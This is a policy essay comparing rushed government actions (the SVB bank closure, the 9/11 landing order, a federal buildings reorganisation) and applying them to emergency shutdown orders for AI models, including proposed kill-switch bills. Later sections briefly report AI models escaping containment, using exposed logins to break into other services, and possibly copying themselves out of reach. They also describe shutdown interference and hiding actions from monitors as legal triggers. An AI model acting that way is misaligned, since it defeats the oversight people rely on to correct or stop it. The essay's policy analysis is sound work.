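The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to a limit and takes over banks that fail. It tries to close a bank on a Friday evening and have customers using it again on Monday. The normal procedure goes like this:

1. The FDIC spends two to three months gathering the bank's records into a "data room", which possible buyers study before they bid.
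2. After business on a Friday, the regulator that licensed the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. This gives the FDIC control of the bank's property and debts.
3. The FDIC transfers the deposits and usually most of the loans to the winning bidder. The law generally requires it to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least.
4. The branches open on Monday under the new owner.

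If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up and run a temporary bank, called a bridge bank. By law, a bridge bank can last two years, with up to three one-year extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and the FDIC*.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion in assets and served technology companies. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The FDIC had planned for a large bank to decline over up to 540 days, including a final stage of about 90 days to prepare the closure. SVB had been on the agency's watch list for 323 days, but the final stage lasted one day, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

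Staff described that weekend in the FDIC's *Systemic Resolution Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), a public transcript.

- **Thursday 9 March 2023:** Depositors withdraw $42 billion in about six hours, or nearly $2 million a second. The FDIC learns how bad the run is at the end of the day, gets staff out of bed and sends them to SVB's branches.
- **Friday 10 March:** California's regulator closes SVB shortly after it opens for the day. The FDIC prepares to pay out insured deposits in full and promises other depositors part of their money soon. That evening it learns that Signature Bank in New York is failing too.
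- **Saturday 11 March:** The FDIC invites bids for SVB, due the next day, and starts preparing as many as three bridge banks.
- **Sunday 12 March:** The bids are too low. The Treasury Secretary invokes a "systemic risk exception", which lets the FDIC set aside the least-cost rule to protect the financial system. The government now guarantees every deposit at both banks.
- **Monday 13 March:** Both bridge banks open.
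- **26 March:** The FDIC agrees to sell most of SVB to First Citizens Bank, six days after a similar deal for Signature.

Ryan Tetrick, the FDIC official in charge of readiness for such closures, told the meeting that even with novel processes, "if we had practiced it, it went pretty well". His example was setting up the bridge banks, which the FDIC had expected to take weeks and staff did in hours. The FDIC had also been recruiting experienced bankers since about 2018 to stand by as chief executives. One of them, Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, agreed on the Sunday to run SVB's bridge bank. He said he might have refused if he hadn't spent years discussing the idea with FDIC staff.

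Staff had to improvise the rest. Nobody had planned to build a data room in one day, which Tetrick called much harder. Some banks refused to treat the bridge bank as SVB's successor and wouldn't complete transactions SVB had started. Some payroll companies refused to process its customers' wages until the FDIC stepped in. On the Tuesday, the FDIC published a letter telling other firms they could deal with the bridge bank normally. The letter helped, but problems with foreign banks continued for the full two weeks. The FDIC had drafts of such letters ready by the time a third bank, First Republic, was close to failing that spring.

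The FDIC dismissed SVB's chief executive and finance chief but kept the other senior managers. Mayopoulos said he couldn't have opened the bank without them, because they understood its customers and computer systems. But they had lost their liability insurance when SVB failed, and some FDIC staff doubted they needed new coverage. Mayopoulos had to explain that the managers wouldn't carry out the FDIC's instructions without it. They also had no agreement on pay. Mayopoulos thought they probably wouldn't have stayed much beyond two weeks, and other important employees were already leaving.

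Mayopoulos called the bridge bank a success "by any reasonable measure", though he ran it and sat on the FDIC's advisory committee. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDIC's readiness was "not sufficiently mature" and its response inefficient. In the branch that plans for such failures, 28 of 97 jobs were vacant. Staff had identified 15 significant technology gaps the year before, and the FDIC managed the response partly because it could use the failed banks' own systems and employees.

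The FDIC also abandoned its first plan, under which customers with large deposits would have lost some of their money, within two days. The final result depended on the government's power to waive its own cost rule. According to a speech reposted by Compliance Alliance, a banking industry group, a bridge bank is generally "a costly, undesirable outcome" because customers keep leaving, and selling a failed bank over the first weekend is usually better.

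Still, the bank reopened on time and insured depositors didn't panic. The parts that staff had practised went well even though they had almost no time, which suggests that speed alone didn't cause the errors.

Buyers need time to work out what a bank's loans are worth, and practice probably couldn't have removed that need. Fortune (2023) reported that the only bid on the first weekend would have cost more than liquidating SVB, but 18 parties came forward once the FDIC extended the sale. The bridge bank was useful mainly because it gave buyers that time.

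### Landing 4,500 aircraft

By 9:03 am on 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the country's air traffic control, and its regional centres in Boston and New York began stopping flights in their areas within minutes. At 9:25 the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia banned take-offs nationwide, while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. After a third aircraft hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the Command Center's operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

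*For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement* (Levin, 2002) reports that controllers gave more than 1,100 flights new destinations in the first 15 minutes. On a normal day they did this for about 20 flights an hour. Almost three-quarters of the aircraft landed within an hour, and Canada took in 252 jets arriving from Europe and Asia. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 pm and that no aircraft had an accident while obeying the order.

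No one had given such an order in an emergency before, but controllers were used to choosing new routes, radioing pilots and keeping aircraft apart. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Sliney said the ban on take-offs was new only in its scale, because the Command Center had often stopped flights to particular areas. Sliney also believed his job gave him the authority to issue both orders. Monte Belger, who had been the FAA's second-in-command, agreed.

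A written plan seems to have mattered less. The government had drawn up detailed procedures in 1971 for clearing the airspace in a defence emergency. But the FAA's leaders in 2001 probably didn't know they existed, according to AIN (2007), an aviation news publication. The agency found them in its archives afterwards. It had also grounded civil aircraft for defence exercises at least three times before.

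The FAA was lucky too. The weather was good across the country, and it was a Tuesday, one of the two quietest days of the week for flying, as Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* pointed out. Most of the morning's first flights from the West Coast hadn't left yet. If it had been late afternoon, controllers might have had to land as many as 7,500 aircraft.

The order probably didn't prevent an attack, because hijackers had already seized all four aircraft they used that day. Sliney couldn't have known that, and several false reports of further hijackings came in during the morning. Restarting flights needed more thought than stopping them. A military officer quoted in *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* said staff began working out how to reopen the airspace only after they had cleared it, and they needed to get police and firefighting aircraft flying again soon. Civil flights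 resumed gradually, starting two days later.

### The response that failed the same morning

The FAA handled the hijackings themselves much worse. Under its procedure, controllers who needed help from fighter jets had to tell their supervisors, who would pass the news up to headquarters. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre, which would ask the Defense Secretary's office. The procedure assumed that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to find, there would be time for all these calls, and the hijackers would want to land and negotiate. The 9/11 Commission's staff found it "unsuited in every respect" to what happened.

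The longest warning the military got on September 11, 2001 was nine minutes, and it got that only because managers in Boston bypassed the procedure and phoned an air defence centre directly. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United Airlines Flight 93. They were told that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center asked headquarters about fighters again, and someone there replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." The aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, and the military first heard about the hijacking four minutes later.

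This is better evidence than a comparison between different agencies, because it shows one organisation responding to the same attack on the same morning. The organisation did well at work its staff did every day under a manager who could decide alone, and badly where staff had to follow a procedure that few people at headquarters remembered and that required several levels of approval.

The FAA is good at closing airspace, but it may not always have a good reason to do it. On 11 February 2026 it closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for what it said would be ten days, then reopened it within hours. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that airlines cancelled 14 flights and that some medical evacuation flights had to change course. The city's mayor heard about the closure only after the FAA announced it.

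The administration blamed the airspace closure on drones flown by Mexican drug cartels. People familiar with the matter said that border officials had used a military anti-drone laser without coordinating with the FAA, which then closed the airspace to protect airliners. Their account is more convincing, because cartel drones cross that border almost every day and hardly ever lead to an airport closure. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet about the laser on 20 February, according to DW. Controllers closed the airspace quickly and safely, but the closure might have been unnecessary if officials had met first.

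### A slower reorganisation that went worse

The Public Buildings Service, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), looks after about 8,500 buildings that the federal government owns or leases. In March 2025 it began a reorganisation that replaced its 11 regional offices with a more centralised structure. Its staff fell from more than 5,600 at the end of 2024 to about 3,100 by November 2025. Most of those who left did so through resignation offers and other voluntary schemes, and the rest were laid off. The service withdrew 392 layoff notices in September 2025.

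There were good reasons to reorganise. One agency that rents offices through the service said dealing with its regions could feel like dealing with 11 different GSAs. Former heads of the service complained that it was unclear whether the regions or the central office had the final say.

GAO lists 12 leading practices for reforming agencies, with 58 questions to ask about them. For *Federal Real Property* (2026), its auditors chose the four practices that seemed most relevant and used nine of the questions.

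| Leading practice | GAO's score | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing goals and outcomes | Partially aligned | Measures to show whether the reorganisation met its goals |
| Involving employees and key stakeholders | Partially aligned | A plan to collect and use feedback from staff and tenant agencies |
| Managing and monitoring | Partially aligned | A plan with milestones for tracking progress |
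| Strategic workforce planning | Partially aligned | An analysis of what staff the service needed before it cut them |

The identical scores are not very informative, because GAO scored each question separately and called a whole practice "partially aligned" whenever the answers to its questions differed. Workforce planning got that score even though officials admitted that they had done no planning before the cuts. They offered deferred resignation to everyone in the service, whatever their job, and only afterwards began looking for gaps in skills. In December 2025 they still didn't know how many more people they needed.

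One tenant agency told GAO that it no longer knew whom to contact. Another couldn't give up unneeded offices on schedule because the service now had fewer specialists to estimate the cost of preparing a space for another occupant. Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* noted that selling underused buildings was one of the administration's own priorities.

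The service may have become more consistent since then, but it would struggle to prove this. It had paused its main tenant satisfaction survey by July 2025, and it added no questions about the reorganisation when it restarted the survey in December. GSA agreed with GAO's four recommendations and reported some progress, but GAO still lists all four as open.

### What differed

The Public Buildings Service had about seven months between starting the reorganisation and formally adopting the new structure, while the FDIC had a weekend and the FAA had minutes. If speed were the main cause of errors, the service should have made the fewest.

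| | Silicon Valley Bank | Landing order of 2001 | Public Buildings Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known targets | On a watch list for 323 days | Ordinary flights were on controllers' screens | All staff could take the resignation offer |
| Rehearsal | Staff had practised some steps | Controllers redirected flights every day | No workforce planning before the cuts |
| Clear authority | The law says who can close a bank and who takes over | The manager on duty gave the order | Lawsuits and changes of leadership delayed the plan |
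| People stayed in post | Most managers stayed for two weeks | Mostly, though staff evacuated some centres | The workforce fell by 45 percent |
| Defined end | A sale, within five years at most | None at first | A new structure, but no measure of success |

Rehearsal has the strongest support as an explanation, since it also accounts for why some parts of the SVB weekend went well and others went badly. Keeping staff is a close second. The FDIC removed the two people it held most responsible and kept those who could run the bank, while the Public Buildings Service let people leave without first checking which skills it would lose.

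Clear authority helped most when it belonged to someone close to the work. Sliney didn't have to persuade anyone, but the controllers who wanted fighters for Flight 93 had to wait for headquarters. The systemic risk exception, by contrast, required two-thirds votes from the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and then a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president. Officials still did all this in a weekend because the law already specified whose agreement they needed.

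The case for a defined end is weaker. The landing order had none, and the FAA's closure in El Paso was announced for ten days but lasted a few hours. A planned end did help the FDIC, which could tell customers and staff that the bridge bank was temporary and look for a buyer from the start.

### How far to trust the comparison

Three main cases is a very small sample, and the two successes were chosen because they are known to have gone well. A critic could probably find fast government actions that failed despite careful rehearsal. Much of the favourable evidence on SVB also comes from people who worked on the response, although the inspector general's criticisms make it unlikely that the FDIC has hidden a disaster.

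The tasks differed too. The FDIC and the FAA wanted to protect a system and get it running again, whereas the Public Buildings Service was making permanent cuts. Losing 45 percent of its staff might have caused some of its trouble even if it had planned carefully. A fairer test would compare two agencies that made equally deep cuts equally fast, but only one of which had worked out beforehand what staff it needed.

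The biggest weakness is that both successes dealt with familiar problems. The FDIC has been closing banks since 1933, and controllers redirect aircraft whenever there is a storm. The hijackings were new, so the response to them may have failed as much because the attack was unfamiliar as because officials lacked practice. These cases therefore support rehearsing the parts of an emergency that officials can foresee, such as whom to call and how to switch something off safely. They are much weaker evidence that rehearsal helps in an emergency unlike the one officials rehearsed.

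## Which lessons carry over to AI, and when is a hurried order worth its errors?

The bank closure and the landing order show how to carry out a fast decision well, but they are little help in judging whether to make one. In the 2025 cuts, officials picked targets by a convenient rule, didn't ask the people who knew the work, granted exceptions that nobody could use, and didn't check the results. Hurried officials could easily repeat these mistakes with AI, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models is the best test so far of whether they do.

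### Did the same errors recur?

The problem of relying on a convenient rule carried over to AI, since nationality was as poor a guide to danger in June 2026 as probationary status had been to the value of someone's work in 2025. Export controls also leave a large gap. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. So the government's fastest tool works only on models that a company could switch off itself.

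The exemptions of 26 June used a better rule, a list of named institutions. Reddie sees policy moving in this direction, towards controlling who may use a model and for what purpose. Such rules would fit the danger more closely, but developers would have to judge what each customer is doing, and their commercial interests don't always match the public's.

It is less clear that officials failed to consult experts. They showed Amazon's jailbreak report to the NSA and spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the public still doesn't know whether any third party validated Amazon's claim. On the night of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials had specialists to ask at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, which has carried out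 more than 40 evaluations of AI models.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of outside practitioners called the order misguided. They said so afterwards, and probably without seeing everything the NSA had. Even so, officials in June sought more input than the Education Department, which cancelled research contracts without consulting the head of its research office.

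The June order also let Americans keep using Fable 5, but this exception failed because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. The waiver for life-saving foreign aid had failed for a similar reason, because officials granted it without keeping the staff and payment systems it relied on. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control", and the same is true of an exemption. The later exemptions for Mythos 5 worked within days because Anthropic already knew who those users were and still had engineers to reconnect them.

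Nobody seems to have checked whether the June order did any good. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked "what did Friday actually buy us?" and answered that it certainly wasn't safety. The government doesn't appear to have published its own answer. Checking would be harder than auditing DOGE's savings, because prevented attacks don't leave records the way contracts do, but it wouldn't be impossible. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Someone could have used that data to find out how many people had used Amazon's technique before the shutdown, and what they had used it for.

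### Where the comparison breaks down

No outside threat forced the administration to make the 2025 cuts. Nobody would have come to harm if the Education Department had taken another month to decide which contracts to keep. Haste achieved very little, so almost nothing offset the errors. In a real AI emergency, haste might save lives, which would justify some errors. The cuts are therefore good evidence about which mistakes people make in a hurry, but poor evidence about whether they should hurry.

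Some critics say that disruption was part of the plan. Kamarck (2026), in *The DOGE Time Bombs*, argues that DOGE put "speed, ideology, and disruption" ahead of consequences and public safety. Kamarck, who helped run the Clinton administration's "Reinventing Government" programme, contrasts DOGE with that programme, which relied on data and experienced civil servants. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, write that Elon Musk's vision of a government powered by AI was more about consolidating power than benefiting the public. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) puts more of the blame on zeal for quick progress and a poor understanding of what the government does.

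If the aim was disruption, the damage shows little about how well-meaning officials would behave under pressure. The evidence on intent is mixed. The Energy Department began calling back its nuclear weapons staff within a day, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted chaos. But the Education Department kept civil rights staff at home on full pay for months although no court had ordered it to, and haste can't explain that. The nuclear case is the better guide to an AI emergency because it looks more like an honest mistake.

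A government can also reach a few AI companies much more easily than hundreds of federal offices. In June one letter was enough, which left clerks few chances to make a mistake. But a mistaken order about a model cuts off everyone who uses it, whereas each mistaken layoff notice at the health department went to one employee. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses will need a second model ready to take over.

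The most important difference is that a missed AI emergency might be irreversible, whereas a government that dismisses too many people can usually rehire some of them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the company disclosed in July 2026, gives some idea of the timescale. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. OpenAI contained that incident, but a more capable system might use four days to copy itself onto machines that officials couldn't find, and no later order could undo that.

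This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms when stopping an AI system than when cutting a budget, though it doesn't settle how many more.

### A worked example

Fable 5's safeguards involve the same trade-off on a small scale. Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wrongly blocked request wastes a few minutes of one user's time. Withdrawing the whole model by mistake does far more harm, so officials should want better evidence before withdrawing a model than a classifier needs to block a request.

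How much better depends on quantities that nobody knows, but invented figures can show how they interact. All the numbers below are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. If it is, an order that works prevents 100 units of harm. A hurried order has a 0.5 chance of working and does 5 units of collateral damage whether the threat is real or not. Acting now is therefore worth:

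0.5 × 100 × *p* − 5 = 50*p* − 5

Doing nothing counts as zero, so acting now beats it when *p* is above 0.10.

Now suppose that officials spend three days preparing. They find out who depends on the model, arrange exceptions that work, and trace any other copies. The chance of success rises to 0.8 and the collateral damage falls to 2 units, but some of the harm happens while they prepare. If 30 percent of it does, 70 units are left to prevent, and waiting is worth:

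0.8 × 70 × *p* − 2 = 56*p* − 2

That is more than 50*p* − 5 for any *p*. Officials should take the three days even if they are certain the threat is real, because the better order more than makes up for the lost time.

If 60 percent of the harm happens in those three days, only 40 units are left, and waiting is worth 32*p* − 2. Acting now is then better when *p* is above 1/6, or about 0.17.

Waiting might also reveal that the threat isn't real. In the extreme case, three days are enough to expose every false alarm before the order does any damage. Officials then lose the 2 units only when the threat is real, so with 60 percent of the harm already done, waiting is worth 32*p* − 2*p* = 30*p*. Acting now is better only when *p* is above 0.25.

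| Chance the threat is real | Act now | Wait, 30% of harm happens first | Wait, 60% happens first | Wait, 60% happens first, all false alarms exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |

With these figures, waiting is better unless more than about 41 percent of the harm would happen in the three days. Criminals gradually learning to use a jailbreak would probably do a much smaller share of their harm in that time. A system copying itself from one computer to another might do most of its damage on the first day.

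Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, has proposed an emergency procedure with the same timescale. A new agency would take 72 hours to review an acute threat, issue a temporary order if necessary, and publish its full written reasons within 30 days. Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that three days would be enough because the reviewers would be checking only one specific claim and would already have results from testing the model before its release.

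Agencies might abandon an elaborate review in a real crisis. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) is mainly about how the government should use AI itself, but it warns that agencies drop burdensome safety measures when they lack the capacity to comply, especially in a crisis.

Officials could expose some false alarms in much less than three days. Suppose the harm arrives at a steady rate, so that 60 percent in three days means 5 percent in six hours. Suppose also that officials spend six hours on a check that catches every false alarm, then issue the same hurried order if the threat is real. Checking first is worth 0.5 × 95*p* − 5*p*, or 42.5*p*, and acting without the check is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. No real check would be perfect, but the tests Anthropic finished by the night of the June order suggest that a useful one can be quick.

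The 100 units stand for the harm that the order would prevent, which may be much less than the harm that attackers could do. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan about using a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine", which means locking its files for extortion. If attackers can do that with other models, withdrawing Fable prevents very little harm, and the order is worth close to −5 even when the threat is real.

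### What the sum leaves out

A government that acted whenever *p* reached 0.10 would, on average, order nine needless shutdowns for each real emergency. The calculation subtracts 5 units for each shutdown and assumes that earlier shutdowns don't affect later ones, but companies and their customers would remember the false alarms. If that experience made them slower to comply and the chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.25, acting now would be worth 25*p* − 5, and *p* would have to be above 0.20 to justify it.

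After the June order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). That would leave officials worse informed in the next emergency. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister of France, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. If foreign customers move to models that Washington can't switch off, future orders will achieve less.

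So far there is little sign that companies have become less cooperative. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about three weeks after the government lifted the June controls, and several laboratories reportedly paused their cryptography research that autumn at the government's request. Neither is strong evidence, because OpenAI would have struggled to hide an attack on another company and the laboratories may have agreed out of fear. One shutdown is also not enough to show how a series of false alarms would affect cooperation.

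The collateral damage is hard to count as well, because some of it takes a long time to appear. Third Way's *DOGE Time Bombs*, the full version of Kamarck's essay, lists areas where the 2025 cuts may have done damage that hasn't shown yet, including Social Security databases, air travel and emergency warnings. Officials who judged an AI order a week later would see the frozen software but miss, for example, a security flaw that defenders would have found without the order.

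The most difficult number to estimate is *p*, the chance that a particular alarm is real, because there have been too few alarms to work out a rate. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* cites leaders of AI companies who put the chance that their technology will cause human extinction at 10 to 25 percent. That figure can't serve as *p* because it is an estimate for the technology as a whole.

Early signs of an AI emergency may also look like ordinary trouble. In November 2026 a series of outages and attacks affected organisations including Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the administration insisted the incidents weren't linked. An official already worried about rogue AI could easily have suspected that they were.

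If one sensible adviser puts *p* at 0.05 and another at 0.40, officials can't use the calculation to decide whether to act now. They could instead look for a response that works reasonably well at either value. Rasser suggests remedies that escalate with the severity of the problem. A narrow jailbreak would need only a patch and monitoring, while more serious problems would lead to closer logging of user activity, then restricted access, and finally an emergency order.

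Suppose officials impose a limited restriction at once, such as closing the model to new customers, while they prepare a full order. The restriction does 1 unit of harm and prevents a quarter of the harm that would otherwise occur in the first three days. The full order then follows on the same terms as before. If 60 percent of the harm would otherwise occur in those three days, this approach is worth 15*p* + 32*p* − 3, or 47*p* − 3. It is better than the full hurried order unless *p* is above two-thirds, and better than waiting when *p* is above about 0.07. At 0.05 it does slightly more harm than good, but much less net harm than the hurried order. This result depends on officials having a restriction that does some good and little harm, which they may not have if the system has already escaped.

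The calculation also assumes that officials are trying to prevent harm. Some of the fiercest disagreement about kill switches is over whether anyone should rely on that assumption.

### Missed emergencies or abuse of power?

People who worry most about missed emergencies point out that a government can apologise for a needless shutdown and switch the model back on, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Their best argument is that when the possible harm is large enough, even a small chance of it justifies acting. If the harm in the example were 10,000 units instead of 100, acting now would beat doing nothing whenever *p* was above 0.001.

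They also argue that the government isn't equipped to move fast enough. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says that someone who spotted a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. In June, officials already knew whom to call and reached Amodei quickly, but they still failed to persuade him.

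Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, add a commercial argument. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement released by Lieu's office. Beall expects developers who can stop their AI agents to win customers that their competitors can't. This is plausible, but it is a much stronger reason for companies to be able to stop their own systems than for the government to be able to order them to.

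The public seems to share the fear of a missed emergency. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. But the paper calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

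People who worry more about abuse can reply that if a claim of catastrophe justifies an order even at odds of one in a thousand, anyone who can get officials to take such a claim seriously can have a competitor's product withdrawn. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim". In June the claim came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models. Rasser objects to a system in which the outcome depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

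The best argument on this side, though, is that when officials don't publish their evidence, outsiders can't tell an honest order from a vindictive one. Nolan reported that Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote on X that it was impossible to tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". There was reason to suspect a grudge. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". A federal judge later found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in their earlier dispute.

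A senior administration official defended the controls, telling Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Nolan cites another official, who said the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Any future model that did would have to go through the government before its release. That principle is fair if officials apply it to every company, but outsiders can't check whether they do without seeing the tests.

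Even well-meaning officials can overreach after a scare. An essay in Lawfare describes how some in the administration went from allowing unrestricted releases to proposing that developers first prove their models safe, as drug companies must with new medicines. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the kill switches the Kill Switch Act would require for AI agents would themselves threaten critical infrastructure. That danger will grow as utilities and banks hand more work to agents that someone could suddenly turn off.

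The two camps agree that the government should sometimes be able to stop an AI model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei, the chief executive whose models the government took offline, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties two days before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei's essay also said the government should be able to block a model if the testing found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism. The camps still disagree about how much evidence officials need and who checks it.

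Whether a hurried order is worth its errors should depend on how fast the harm would spread. If a system is copying itself across the internet, officials can't wait for an outside review, and people who fear missing an emergency have the better case. Their case is much weaker for a jailbreak that has been available for three days and unlocks abilities several other models also have.

Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government and have emergency orders lapse if officials missed the deadlines for independent validation and written reasons. This would be a small obstacle in a real emergency, when the evidence would probably be easier to find after a few days than at the start, but a much larger one for an official with a grudge. Under such a rule, the June order could not have lasted 18 days without an independent finding, and Anthropic's customers could have read the reasons for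 it.

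## Who would carry out an emergency order, and are they ready?

Two bills in Congress would replace improvised orders like the one in June 2026 with a legal procedure for stopping a dangerous AI model. Neither had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge and let it act before any harm occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after something has gone wrong.

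### What the bills would allow

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary order a frontier model suspended or restricted. Such an order could stop a developer from training the model, releasing it or using it internally.

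The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

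A Secretary could argue that a catastrophic risk is imminent even if the harm is months away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, which could be present today. A court might read the definition more strictly.

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
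2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing within the department. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
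5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps government bodies and companies defend their computer systems. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

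The Homeland Security Secretary could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", in which an AI system interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour. So the bill sets a much lower bar for harm than the FRONTIER Act does, but the incident must already have happened. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives a different impression by describing a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

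The bills can be compared on the points where earlier hurried orders went wrong.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Scope | Training, release or internal use, in whole or in part | Running a model and access to it, with no mention of training |
| Evidence | A preliminary basis at first, then written findings | A determination that an incident occurred, then a report to Congress |
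| Exceptions | Officials can limit an order to certain users or uses | Companies must be able to suspend individual accounts |
| Rehearsal | Nothing required | A working shutdown capability, but no drills |
| Exit | Time limits, and stated conditions for lifting the order | No end date or conditions |
| Appeal | A department hearing, with no court review until a final order | A petition to the department within 48 hours, or to a court within 60 days |

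The Kill Switch Act does more than the FRONTIER Act to make sure an order works. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check the company's compliance by audit, inspection or other technical means. The FRONTIER Act has no such check, although its penalties for disobedience include up to ten years in prison.

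Neither bill would make officials find out who depends on a model before they switch it off. The Kill Switch Act comes closer, because Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier model. Being able to suspend one group of users should also make it easier to spare another, provided the company knows who they are, which Anthropic did not in June.

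Rehearsal gets the least attention, although it seems to have mattered most in the bank closure and the aircraft landings. A company could satisfy the Kill Switch Act with a shutdown tool that its staff had never used under pressure. A proposed British amendment on data centre shutdowns would require drills.

### The June order under each bill

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the June order, would also decide under the FRONTIER Act. But the act would have required his letter to describe the danger, set out the conditions for lifting the order and, if Anthropic could fix the problem, explain how. Anthropic spent much of those 18 days trying to find out what would satisfy the government.

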